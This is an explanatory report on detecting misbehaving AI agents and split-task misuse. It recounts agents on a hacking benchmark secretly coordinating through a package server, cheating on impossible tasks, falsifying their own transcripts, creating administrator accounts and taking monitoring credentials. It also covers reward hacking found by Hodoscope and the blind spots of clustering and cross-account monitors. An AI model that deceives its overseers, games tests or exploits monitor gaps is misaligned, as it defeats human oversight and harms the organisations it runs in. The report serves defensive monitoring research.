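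To calculate this figure, OpenAI would have needed to know about the board. Without knowing about it, OpenAI could still have compared Artifactory requests per hour between agents on solved and unsolved tasks. Agents with hard tasks may legitimately try more software, so a moderate difference would be weak evidence of misbehaviour. A large difference would at least have been a reason to check what the agents were storing.

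Adjusting for the task could have hidden this difference, because earlier runs of an unsolvable task would contain the same probing. The analyst has to compare different tasks as well as runs of the same task.

A correct answer can be suspicious if the task could not be solved as intended. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, yet models had solved all but 22% of them. Unless that estimate is too high, some agents must have reached correct answers in unintended ways. Investigators with a list of the impossible tasks would know which successful runs to inspect.

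The misuse was also clear from storage records. OpenAI wiped Artifactory's cache when it rebuilt the server on 6 July. By 20 July, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million were messages or fragments of files that agents had sent each other. Wijk and colleagues believe that more than 90% of the rest related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that under 5% looked like ordinary use, so fewer than a million of the 20 million entries were probably legitimate. A language model drew the sample for the 90% estimate, and the 5% figure comes from an initial inspection, but ordinary use would have to be many times more common than estimated for most of the entries to be legitimate.

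A small minority of agents could stand out partly because they created so many entries on the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. A statistic that counts each agent once, such as the share of agents with unusual traffic, might have risen only slightly. But between 7 and 13 July the board gained about 1.1 million entries, an average of more than 900 per participating agent. Most were directories whose names contained the message or a piece of a file, and an agent that only installs software has little reason to create directories on the server.

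OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning-token budgets were more likely to join the board. Because its own staff had set those budgets, high token use in this case indicated more opportunity to misbehave and was not in itself a sign of misbehaviour.

A steady overall rate can also hide a change in severity. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

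### Transcripts that agents falsified

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them, about 7%. In these, the transcript showed either a different command from the one that ran or output that the command had not produced. One agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output as "SPOOFTEST".

The known cases were all small, obvious tests. The agents also had to prepare the falsification with commands that remained visible in the transcript. But the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find.

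The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about half under looser criteria. This matters for anyone who plans to rely on transcripts, because expecting a review was enough to make these agents look for ways to deceive it. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which may be why monitors that read the reasoning do so well on this incident in retrospect.

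The two reports seem to disagree about whether agents' manipulation affected the logs. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts they received from OpenAI contain outputs that agents had altered. Neither report addresses the difference, and the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that nobody edited the logs afterwards, because the logs would then accurately record outputs that agents had already altered.

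Transcripts can also be incomplete without any deception. When a container crashed and restarted from an earlier state, the agent's most recent work disappeared from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but messages already on the board remained. One agent noted in its reasoning that it could see messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

The investigators used the message board to measure how much their transcripts left out. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the responsible agent for another six. They could not trace the remaining message, and one failure in 100 is still compatible with about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the dataset.

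The same check had given a much worse result a week and a half earlier. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an author in that set. When OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale, the result suggested that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. Estimating how much was missing required a record of the messages that was independent of the transcripts.

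The agents may still have been able to alter the server's records. By 19 July, they had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw them succeed, though they had no transcripts from 19 July. The secrets agents obtained that day included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that agents used them. Telemetry is more trustworthy than a transcript only while agents can't control the systems that store it, which is a reason to copy it elsewhere as soon as it arrives.

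Infrastructure records were hard to combine with the transcripts because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests on 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. To match a burst of network traffic to the command that caused it, an analyst needs both records to use the same clock and the same instance identifier from the start.

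Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They had six days on site, OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact what they wrote, and they could not query the main model. There was far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from classification by these agents. The message count is more reliable because it rests mainly on fixed text patterns applied to the server's own records.

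### How often would the same signals be innocent?

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but warning signs are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. Whether the responders were careless in June depends on how many similar alerts they had seen turn out to be false alarms. OpenAI's report doesn't give that number, but the details of the incident suggest that some of the signals were much more ambiguous than others.

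The port sweep was ambiguous because it came from a hacking test. Agents in such a test are supposed to probe computers, so a security tool watching them will probably raise many alerts about behaviour that is part of the task. The sweep was suspicious because it took place outside the machines that the agents had permission to attack.

High request volume can also occur without misbehaviour. If 30,000 agents start within the same ten minutes and each requests 40 packages, the server receives 2,000 requests a second. An outage by itself is therefore weak evidence of misbehaviour, though the outage did lead people to inspect the server.

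The size of a spike in sudden terminations can also be misleading. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents on the board stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. They had probably crashed their own runs while experimenting with false tool outputs, though the investigators didn't confirm this. Early on 12 July, a far larger group stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process killed the agents. If both explanations are right, only the smaller spike was evidence of misbehaviour.

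New administrator accounts have fewer innocent explanations. Agents created two on 26 June, nine minutes apart. Employees sometimes create such accounts, but probably not many on a package server, and a responder can ask the people in charge of the server whether they created a new one. An alert on every new administrator account would have gone off a day before the port sweep and nine days before responders discovered an unauthorised account. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

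The identity-related calls of 19 July were probably similar, since a package server rarely has to look up who holds which permissions elsewhere in the company. This may be partly why responders stopped the evaluation that day and not in June.

OpenAI could test these judgements by fixing the alarm thresholds, applying them to several ordinary months of its own records, and checking how often each alarm would have gone off and what responders would have found. A baseline from June would already include the behaviour the alarms are supposed to catch, because agents were writing their own files to Artifactory by 20 April and messages by 12 May.

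## How can unknown kinds of misbehaviour be found by comparing groups of agents?

OpenAI could have counted the files on its package server at any time, but only someone who already suspected the server would have thought to do so. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for can compare groups of agents, such as different models on the same tasks or one model on different kinds of task. If one group often does something that another hardly ever does, the difference is worth investigating.

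### From transcripts to a distribution of actions

Agent software stores transcripts in many formats. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to convert them into a single stream of events, each one a prompt, message, piece of reasoning, tool call or tool output. An analyst can then sort the events into kinds and calculate each kind's share of the total.

The simplest way to sort agent behaviour is by a fixed list of categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) uses categories such as "reasoning", "executing" and "evaluating". Executing made up 17.3% of the labelled passages from one agent system, 20.3% from a second and 29.5% from a third. Agents with different designs will differ like this without any misbehaviour.

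A fixed list of behaviours has no category for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. The category "executing", for example, covers both an agent that runs its tests and one that copies the answer from somewhere it shouldn't look. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* keeps features that are stable across tasks and differ between models. This suits a general profile of a model, but it could also discard features that reveal cheating on only a few tasks.

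### Testing whether two groups differ

Suppose two groups of coding agents each take 1,000 actions.

| Kind of action | Group A | Group B | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | 40% | 42% | −2 |
| Edit a file | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Run tests | 25% | 27% | −2 |
| Browse the project's history | 5% | 1% | +4 |

A two-sample test measures how easily chance could produce such differences if both groups behaved alike. Many of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out in full. It requires a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two observations are. If x and x′ are random actions from group A, and y and y′ from group B, then

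MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. This is the similarity within each group minus twice the similarity between the groups. It is zero if the distributions are the same and, for suitable kernels, only then.

For kinds of action, k can be 1 for two actions of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between shares, here 0.0004 + 0 + 0.0004 + 0.0016 = 0.0024. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really running that model, by comparing the tools chosen in response to test prompts.

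A permutation test can show whether 0.0024 is larger than expected by chance. The analyst pools the data, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. If all 2,000 actions were independent, a value of 0.0024 or more would occur by chance about one time in six. The test would therefore not flag the difference, even though group A browses the history five times as often as group B.

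Gretton and colleagues' statistic misses the change in the rare action because random variation in the common actions hides it. Pearson's chi-squared test divides each squared difference by a measure of how common that kind of action is. On the same data it gives 27.9, a value that chance would exceed about four times in a million. The choice of statistic could therefore determine whether anyone notices rare misbehaviour. Gretton and colleagues note that theirs may not be the best choice for categories.

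Both calculations assume independent actions, but actions from one transcript are closely related. If a single agent made all 50 visits to the history, group A as a whole may be no different from group B. The analyst should therefore shuffle whole transcripts rather than single actions.

Even with these corrections, the test result is often of little use, because different models nearly always behave differently. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a classifier could usually tell which of several known models was operating a web browser from what it did and when. Copies of one model can also appear to differ. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated an MMD test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares models' text output, and found large distances between instances of the same model. It attributes these distances to differences in the software that runs the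 instances. When the test was used on smaller models to detect a switch to a compressed version, it succeeded less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is its false positive rate.

More data helps, but Gretton and colleagues show that no test can find every difference at a fixed sample size. In a version of their example, a group of agents picks its actions at random from a million recorded normal actions. About 60% of the time, a sample of 1,000 actions contains no repeats and looks exactly like fresh normal behaviour.

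MMD can also show where two groups differ, through what statisticians call its witness function:

w(t) = E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)].

This is how much more similar the action t is, on average, to group A's actions than to group B's. The last column of the table shows its values for the example. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026), a paper motivated by particle physics, explains how this differs from looking for outliers. An ordinary observation can contribute to the difference between two samples because there are too many like it, while a bizarre observation that occurs once may contribute almost nothing. Programmers browse a project's history all the time, so no single visit in group A would look odd.

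### How Hodoscope locates the difference

*Hodoscope*, by Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, applies this idea without a fixed list of actions. The tool works in seven steps:

1. It splits each transcript into actions, usually a tool call together with its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, saying what the agent did and apparently why. Its instructions are to leave out file names and other project details, so that the same act in two projects gets nearly the same summary.
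3. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. An algorithm called t-SNE places each action on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. Hodoscope duplicates the points of smaller groups for this step, so that the largest group does not dictate the layout.
5. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map. It does this by centring a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averaging the hills.
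6. It subtracts the average density of the other groups, and colours the map red where the result is positive and blue where it is negative.
7. A person clicks on points in the red regions and reads the original actions.

For K groups, the density difference of group g at a point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p),

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum runs over every other group h. Suppose that the visits to the project history fill one unit of area on the map. Their average density is then 0.05 for group A and 0.01 for group B, and the difference for A is +0.04. If a third group browses the history as often as A does, A's difference falls to 0.05 − (0.01 + 0.05)/2 = 0.02.

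Zhong and colleagues chose this method over MMD because MMD gives only a single number. With two groups and hills of equal width, the density difference is exactly MMD's witness function for a bell-shaped kernel. Some red regions will appear by chance, and an analyst could use this equivalence to add a permutation test to the map. The researchers didn't, and they describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test.

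Reviewers who prefer a list to a map can use a suggested reading order. Each new action on the list is the one with the highest score, which is a weight based on the density difference multiplied by the distance to the nearest action already listed. The distance factor prevents reviewers from seeing many near-copies of the same action.

A language model writes the summaries, but no model decides whether an action is misbehaviour. In a separate post, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, the team explains that automatic monitors had often accepted an agent's elaborate excuses for cheating. The model that writes the summaries doesn't have to recognise the cheating, as long as it describes similar actions in similar words.

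### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks.

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent receives a real software project with most of the code removed and has to rewrite the missing code. When the researchers compared 15 models, they found a cluster of actions, typical of MiniMax-M2.5, in which the agent browsed the project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the original code there, a previously unknown flaw, and the agent was copying it.

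*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% when Neubig's organisation, which ranks coding agents, removed the history and reran the test. The model's running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost 12 to 13 points each.

All ten published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, apart from rounding, so the test probably had 16 tasks. In that case, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other four models lost two each. A model could easily lose two tasks through ordinary variation between runs, so it is unclear how much they had copied. The case against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because the transcripts show the copying.

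In ImpossibleBench, agents can pass the tests only by cheating, because the tasks contradict their own tests or are otherwise unsolvable. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. They found separate clusters for changing the tests, adding code for special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy a test.

The third case came from SWE-bench, where agents repair known faults in real software. In an early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1, the project history accidentally included future repairs. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used the command that lists this history, but they formed a visible cluster when the researchers compared the model with four others.

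Each investigation took less than ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew it contained cheating and roughly what form it took, although the paper describes the two rediscoveries as blind. Commit0 is better evidence that the tool can reveal something its users did not expect.

The researchers also showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the history searches from SWE-bench, and the model classified it as a routine step. The same model flagged the search after they described the exploit. This is a single example, but it fits the idea that automatic judges need a description of the misbehaviour they are meant to detect.

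### Which parts of the method matter?

Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules to identify clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file in ImpossibleBench. They measured the saving in effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first match. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
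| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reached a confirmed case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. However, the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, a reviewer could have found the first case almost as quickly by reading from the densest parts of the suspect model's own map and ignoring the other models. On Commit0, the comparison raised the number of confirmed cases among the first 20 actions from 3.7 to 5.6, while on SWE-bench the number stayed at 1.3.

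The evidence for comparing groups, rather than mapping them, comes mostly from one benchmark where the comparison was almost ideal. The same model worked on similar tasks, and only one version of the tasks gave it a strong reason to cheat.

HDBSCAN is a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and treats isolated points as noise. The researchers fitted it to the other groups' actions and ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they matched those clusters. Although the researchers chose its settings using the right answers, it did worse than Hodoscope on every test and worse than reading actions at random on SWE-bench. This method ranks any odd action highly, whereas cheating in these tests was a habit that one group repeated. Dorigo makes the same distinction between unusual observations and those that make a sample differ.

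The counts probably understate a reviewer's work. They start from the group that the researchers already knew was misbehaving, whereas a reviewer with 15 models and no prior suspicion might read four actions from each, or 60 in all. The researchers also counted an action as found once it appeared on the list, but a reviewer might not recognise it as misbehaviour, since a single look at a project's history seems innocent. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only one or two of the first 20 actions matched the rules. Some of the rest may have been other kinds of cheating, but the researchers did not measure precision, so the number of harmless clusters a reviewer would have to rule out is unknown.

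### Giving the discoveries to automatic judges

Once people have found a new kind of cheating, they can describe it to a judge that reads every transcript. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench by adding six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to the judge's instructions, which already told it to look for cheating. The table gives the judge's AUC (the probability that it scores a random cheating transcript above a random honest one) and its recall at a 5% false positive rate.

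| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Recall without | Recall with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the weaker judges, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that false positive rate. GPT-5.4-mini, the best judge without them, lost 28 points of recall. The researchers suggest that the examples made it focus on particular tricks and reason less broadly. That is plausible, but they tried only one set of examples on one benchmark. Anyone who adds examples to a good judge should measure its recall again on other kinds of cheating before relying on it.

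### Methods that also test what they find

Later work adds the statistical check that Hodoscope leaves out. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads pairs of responses from two models, typically 20, and describes a possible difference between the models. The method then scores fresh responses for that difference and uses a rank test to check whether the two models' scores really differ. Because it tests many proposed differences, it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. A reviewer would then know roughly how many of the reported differences were due to chance, but would not know how many were harmful.

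In *Insights Generator* (2026), agents do a similar job: each receives a hypothesis, compares groups of transcripts, and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Their instructions require quotations as evidence and forbid general conclusions from comparisons of fewer than 20 transcripts. This method uses a language model as the judge, which Hodoscope's creators wanted to avoid.

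Neither method tests Hodoscope itself. OpenHands seems to be the only outside organisation to have announced regular use of it, where Neubig planned to make such tools part of its benchmark analysis.

### When misbehaviour is evenly spread

Hodoscope depends on misbehaviour being more common in some groups than in others. This assumption nearly failed on Commit0 because, according to the team's post, Claude Opus also copied from the history. History searches made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions. If four of the 14 other models had searched as often and the rest never, the difference between MiniMax-M2.5's rate and the others' average would have been 17.3 × (1 − 4/14), or about 12.4 points. If all 14 had searched as often, the difference would have been zero. It could easily be close to zero among copies of one model, or among models that learned the same trick in similar training.

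Misbehaviour that doesn't show up in one comparison may still show up in another. If every model cheats mainly on unsolved tasks, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done, comparing tasks will reveal a difference that doesn't appear between models. But the reviewer has to think of the right comparison, which takes some prior suspicion. When behaviour changes in every instance at once, the only unaffected group may be instances from before the change.

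A reviewer with no comparison group can still catalogue the agents' behaviour and look for anything disturbing. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes an exploratory project that did this with 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini models. One language model listed notable features of each part of a conversation, an algorithm clustered these features, and another language model rated how much each cluster would interest a safety researcher. The clusters included getting stuck in endless loops and expressing uncertainty about whether a situation was real or role-play. The project did not compare its method with others, and its ranking depends on a model's judgement of what is interesting.

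Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. The researchers acknowledge that a single misbehaving run may form no visible cluster. How much a cluster stands out depends partly on the width of the hills used to estimate density. For 4,006 actions, Hodoscope's rule makes each hill about a fifth as wide as the map's standard deviation. If the other actions form one broad bell shape, a tight cluster with 2% of all actions adds about half the density found at the centre of that shape. If there were a million actions and one in 47,000 was misbehaviour, the rate at which Anthropic's internal monitor blocked actions, there would be about 21 misbehaving actions. Even if they all fell in one spot, they would add only about 0.5% of the density at the centre, which no reviewer would see on a coloured map.

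Counting actions also ignores their order and connections. An agent that reads a password file and then uploads a report may take the same two kinds of action as an honest agent. Dorigo constructed an extreme case in which harmless and anomalous events have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than chance on single events. The anomalous events share a hidden property, which a map of single actions would miss, but analysing many events together can recover some information about which ones are anomalous. This information disappeared when he gave each anomalous event its own hidden property.

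### From benchmarks to live deployments

On a benchmark, every model receives the same tasks, so a difference in actions must come from the model, its setup or chance. On a live service, customers choose their own models and tasks. If a bank uses one model and a games studio another, the map will mostly show the difference between banking and games. A provider could get closer to a benchmark by randomly assigning similar requests to two versions of a model and comparing what they do. It could also compare user accounts, but then the customers would differ.

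The misbehaviour in the three tests was also common, making up 17.3%, 1.1% and 3.3% of the suspect group's actions. Someone reading those actions at random would have found it within a hundred. Comparing groups could save much more reading when misbehaviour is thousands of times rarer, but these experiments give no reason to expect the same success there.

Cost is another obstacle. Summarising and embedding about 11,900 actions cost roughly $35, or 0.3 cents each. At that rate, processing the billion or so decisions that Anthropic's internal monitor screens each month would cost about $3 million. Cheaper models or sampling would reduce the cost, but a sample of one action in a thousand would probably miss all 21 actions in the example above.

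Simpler statistics take less computation but also miss some misbehaviour. Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls*, a talk by a company that sells monitoring software, describes 656 runs of Claude models. The number, order and variety of tool calls identified misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks but were unreliable on vague ones, and 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. The talk's summary doesn't explain how Datadog defined misbehaviour, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The weakness on vague tasks is plausible, because honest agents can approach such tasks in many legitimate ways, and it matters because much of what customers ask of agents is vague.

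## Can a monitor recognise one harmful task split across many accounts?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude instances to carry out the campaign in harmless-looking parts, targeting about 30 organisations and getting into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be doing defensive tests, so even someone who read a whole transcript might have found nothing wrong.

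Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the hackers' software sent several requests a second. That is faster than a person could type them, but plenty of legitimate software sends requests at that rate, so the rate alone would have been weak evidence. In the ten days after noticing the attack, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They must have connected activity from different accounts and sessions to do this, although Anthropic doesn't explain how.

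Other attackers now work in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports this method among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

### Grouping similar conversations with Clio

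Anthropic had been looking for patterns across accounts since at least 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that sorts conversations by subject. It works on a batch, meaning a sample collected beforehand:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers.
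3. The k-means algorithm divides the conversations into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until little changes.
4. A language model reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and description.
5. A language model arranges the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them as a map or a tree.

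Clio's first steps resemble Hodoscope's, but Hodoscope compares groups of agents, while Clio's users look for suspicious clusters in the traffic as a whole. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $49, or about 0.05 cents each.

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases of organised abuse. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In the second, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. In the third, unusually heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people who were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their text enough to escape a search for matching strings, but their conversations were similar enough in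 meaning to be grouped together.

Grouping by similarity is ideal for the first two cases, where the accounts were all doing nearly the same thing, but the parts of a split task can look quite different. The criminal who wants the hospital's passwords makes four different kinds of request, and Clio would probably put them in four separate clusters, each full of innocent requests. The hospital's name connects the four, but Clio's published instructions require the summarising model to leave out all proper nouns. If safety investigations use the same instructions, the first step removes that connection.

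Sampling makes this worse. If a batch contains a random tenth of all conversations, the chance that it includes all four requests is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A campaign of 5,000 similar requests would still contribute about 500 to the batch.

Clio can also reveal what per-conversation checks miss. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared each cluster's average concern score, assigned by a language model, with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures differed, the researchers found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

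Clio assigned 94% of about 19,500 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right broad category, and 84% of a similar set about harmful topics. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and to poor test data, since the model that wrote the conversations was evasive about harmful subjects. The lower figure is still more relevant to safety work. The researchers also warn that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically on the basis of a cluster.

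### Rare behaviour and minimum cluster sizes

For general research on how people use Claude, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because its description might reveal the business of one small company. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. With that limit, Clio would discard a cluster of 40 conversations whether they were harmless or all part of one attack.

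Anthropic turns this privacy limit off for safety investigations, so investigators can see rare behaviour that it hides from most Clio users. These investigations also skip the final check for private information in cluster descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

An attack split across accounts may still go unnoticed, because k-means assigns every conversation to some cluster, however poor the fit. Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that size, four conversations from an attack would make up 4% of a cluster, and the cluster's title would describe the other 96%. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would be too little to form its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for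 finding a single example of extreme misuse.

A batch also takes time to collect, so an analyst may read about an attack after it has finished. To stop one in progress, a monitor has to connect requests as they arrive.

### Remembering what an account asked before

The simplest way to recognise a split task is to keep each user's earlier requests and judge them together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor with this kind of memory consistently did better than a classifier that judged each query alone. It also found that split tasks were much harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In a small language model, jailbreaks produced internal activity similar to that produced by questions the model refused, while the activity from pieces of a split task mostly resembled that from harmless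 questions. Detection became even harder when the attacker mixed in innocent queries.

Keeping a memory for each account only helps if the attacker keeps using the same account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, which may not be unusual for a busy customer. SecurityBrief Asia reported Anthropic's claim that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the traffic collecting Claude's answers with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and judged for itself which accounts were fraudulent. The case still suggests that a well-funded group can afford to open thousands of accounts.

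Two people may also use the same account. In its 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's keys to an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that kept a history for each key could have mixed the thieves' requests with the owner's.

### How an online monitor connects accounts

In May 2026, researchers published a monitor that groups requests by content, whichever account they come from, while the traffic is running. It is "stateful", which means that its decision about a request can depend on earlier ones. It works as follows:

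1. A local monitor gives the request a suspicion score, based only on the conversation it belongs to.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers.
3. The software compares this list with the centres of the existing clusters and assigns the request to the nearest.
4. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in that cluster.
5. If the request or the cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts from the cluster, across sessions and accounts, and decides whether to allow the request.

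The sum in step 4 can reveal evidence that is too weak to notice in one conversation. Suppose a cluster contains 200 requests, and innocent ones typically score 0.05 out of 1. Five pieces of an attack score 0.5 each, so they all pass a local monitor that blocks only above 0.8. They raise the cluster's average by just 0.011, but its five highest scores add up to 2.5, compared with perhaps 1 in an innocent cluster. Higher criticism has the same advantage over an average when few instances misbehave. The attacker can lower the average by adding harmless requests, but not the sum.

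The language model in step 5 receives a summary of the cluster and a list of excerpts, each with its suspicion score and session identifier. Its instructions are to give more weight to suspicious steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to block requests merely because they mention vulnerabilities or security exercises.

The method works only if the pieces are similar enough to share a cluster and at least some of them look slightly suspicious. The hospital attack would probably meet neither condition. A polite email about passwords might score no higher than any other office email, and adding up the scores of four innocent-looking requests in four different clusters reveals nothing. The researchers say that the monitor helps when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence.

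### Comparing with centres instead of transcripts

A monitor could instead compare each request with every earlier one. The first million requests would then require

1 + 2 + … + 999,999 ≈ 500 billion

comparisons, and the next request would require another million. With 5,000 clusters, each request needs only 5,000 comparisons, or 5 billion for the whole million. That is a hundredth of the work, and the cost of the next request depends on how many clusters exist rather than on how many people have used the service.

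Keeping a centre up to date is also cheap. If a cluster has m members with centre c, and a new request has embedding x, the new average is

c + (x − c)/(m + 1).

The software can calculate this without rereading old transcripts. In the researchers' measurements, the computation needed to assign a request and the size of the stored data both grew roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

These savings come with a loss of detail. Two parts of one attack can lie close together but fall into different clusters, so that neither cluster looks suspicious enough to flag. Using fewer, larger clusters makes this less common, but each cluster then contains more harmless requests.

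Most traffic goes through only the scoring and the assignment. The monitor rarely called the slower language model, so about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay. Reading across accounts for every request would take far more computation.

### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which one agent split difficult cybersecurity exercises among other agents that couldn't see the overall goal. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. The researchers hid these attacks in simulated traffic and compared the new monitor with a standard one that judged each conversation alone. Recall is measured over attack campaigns, and the false positive rate over benign conversations.

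| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to flag more than twice as many benign conversations to catch 85% of campaigns.

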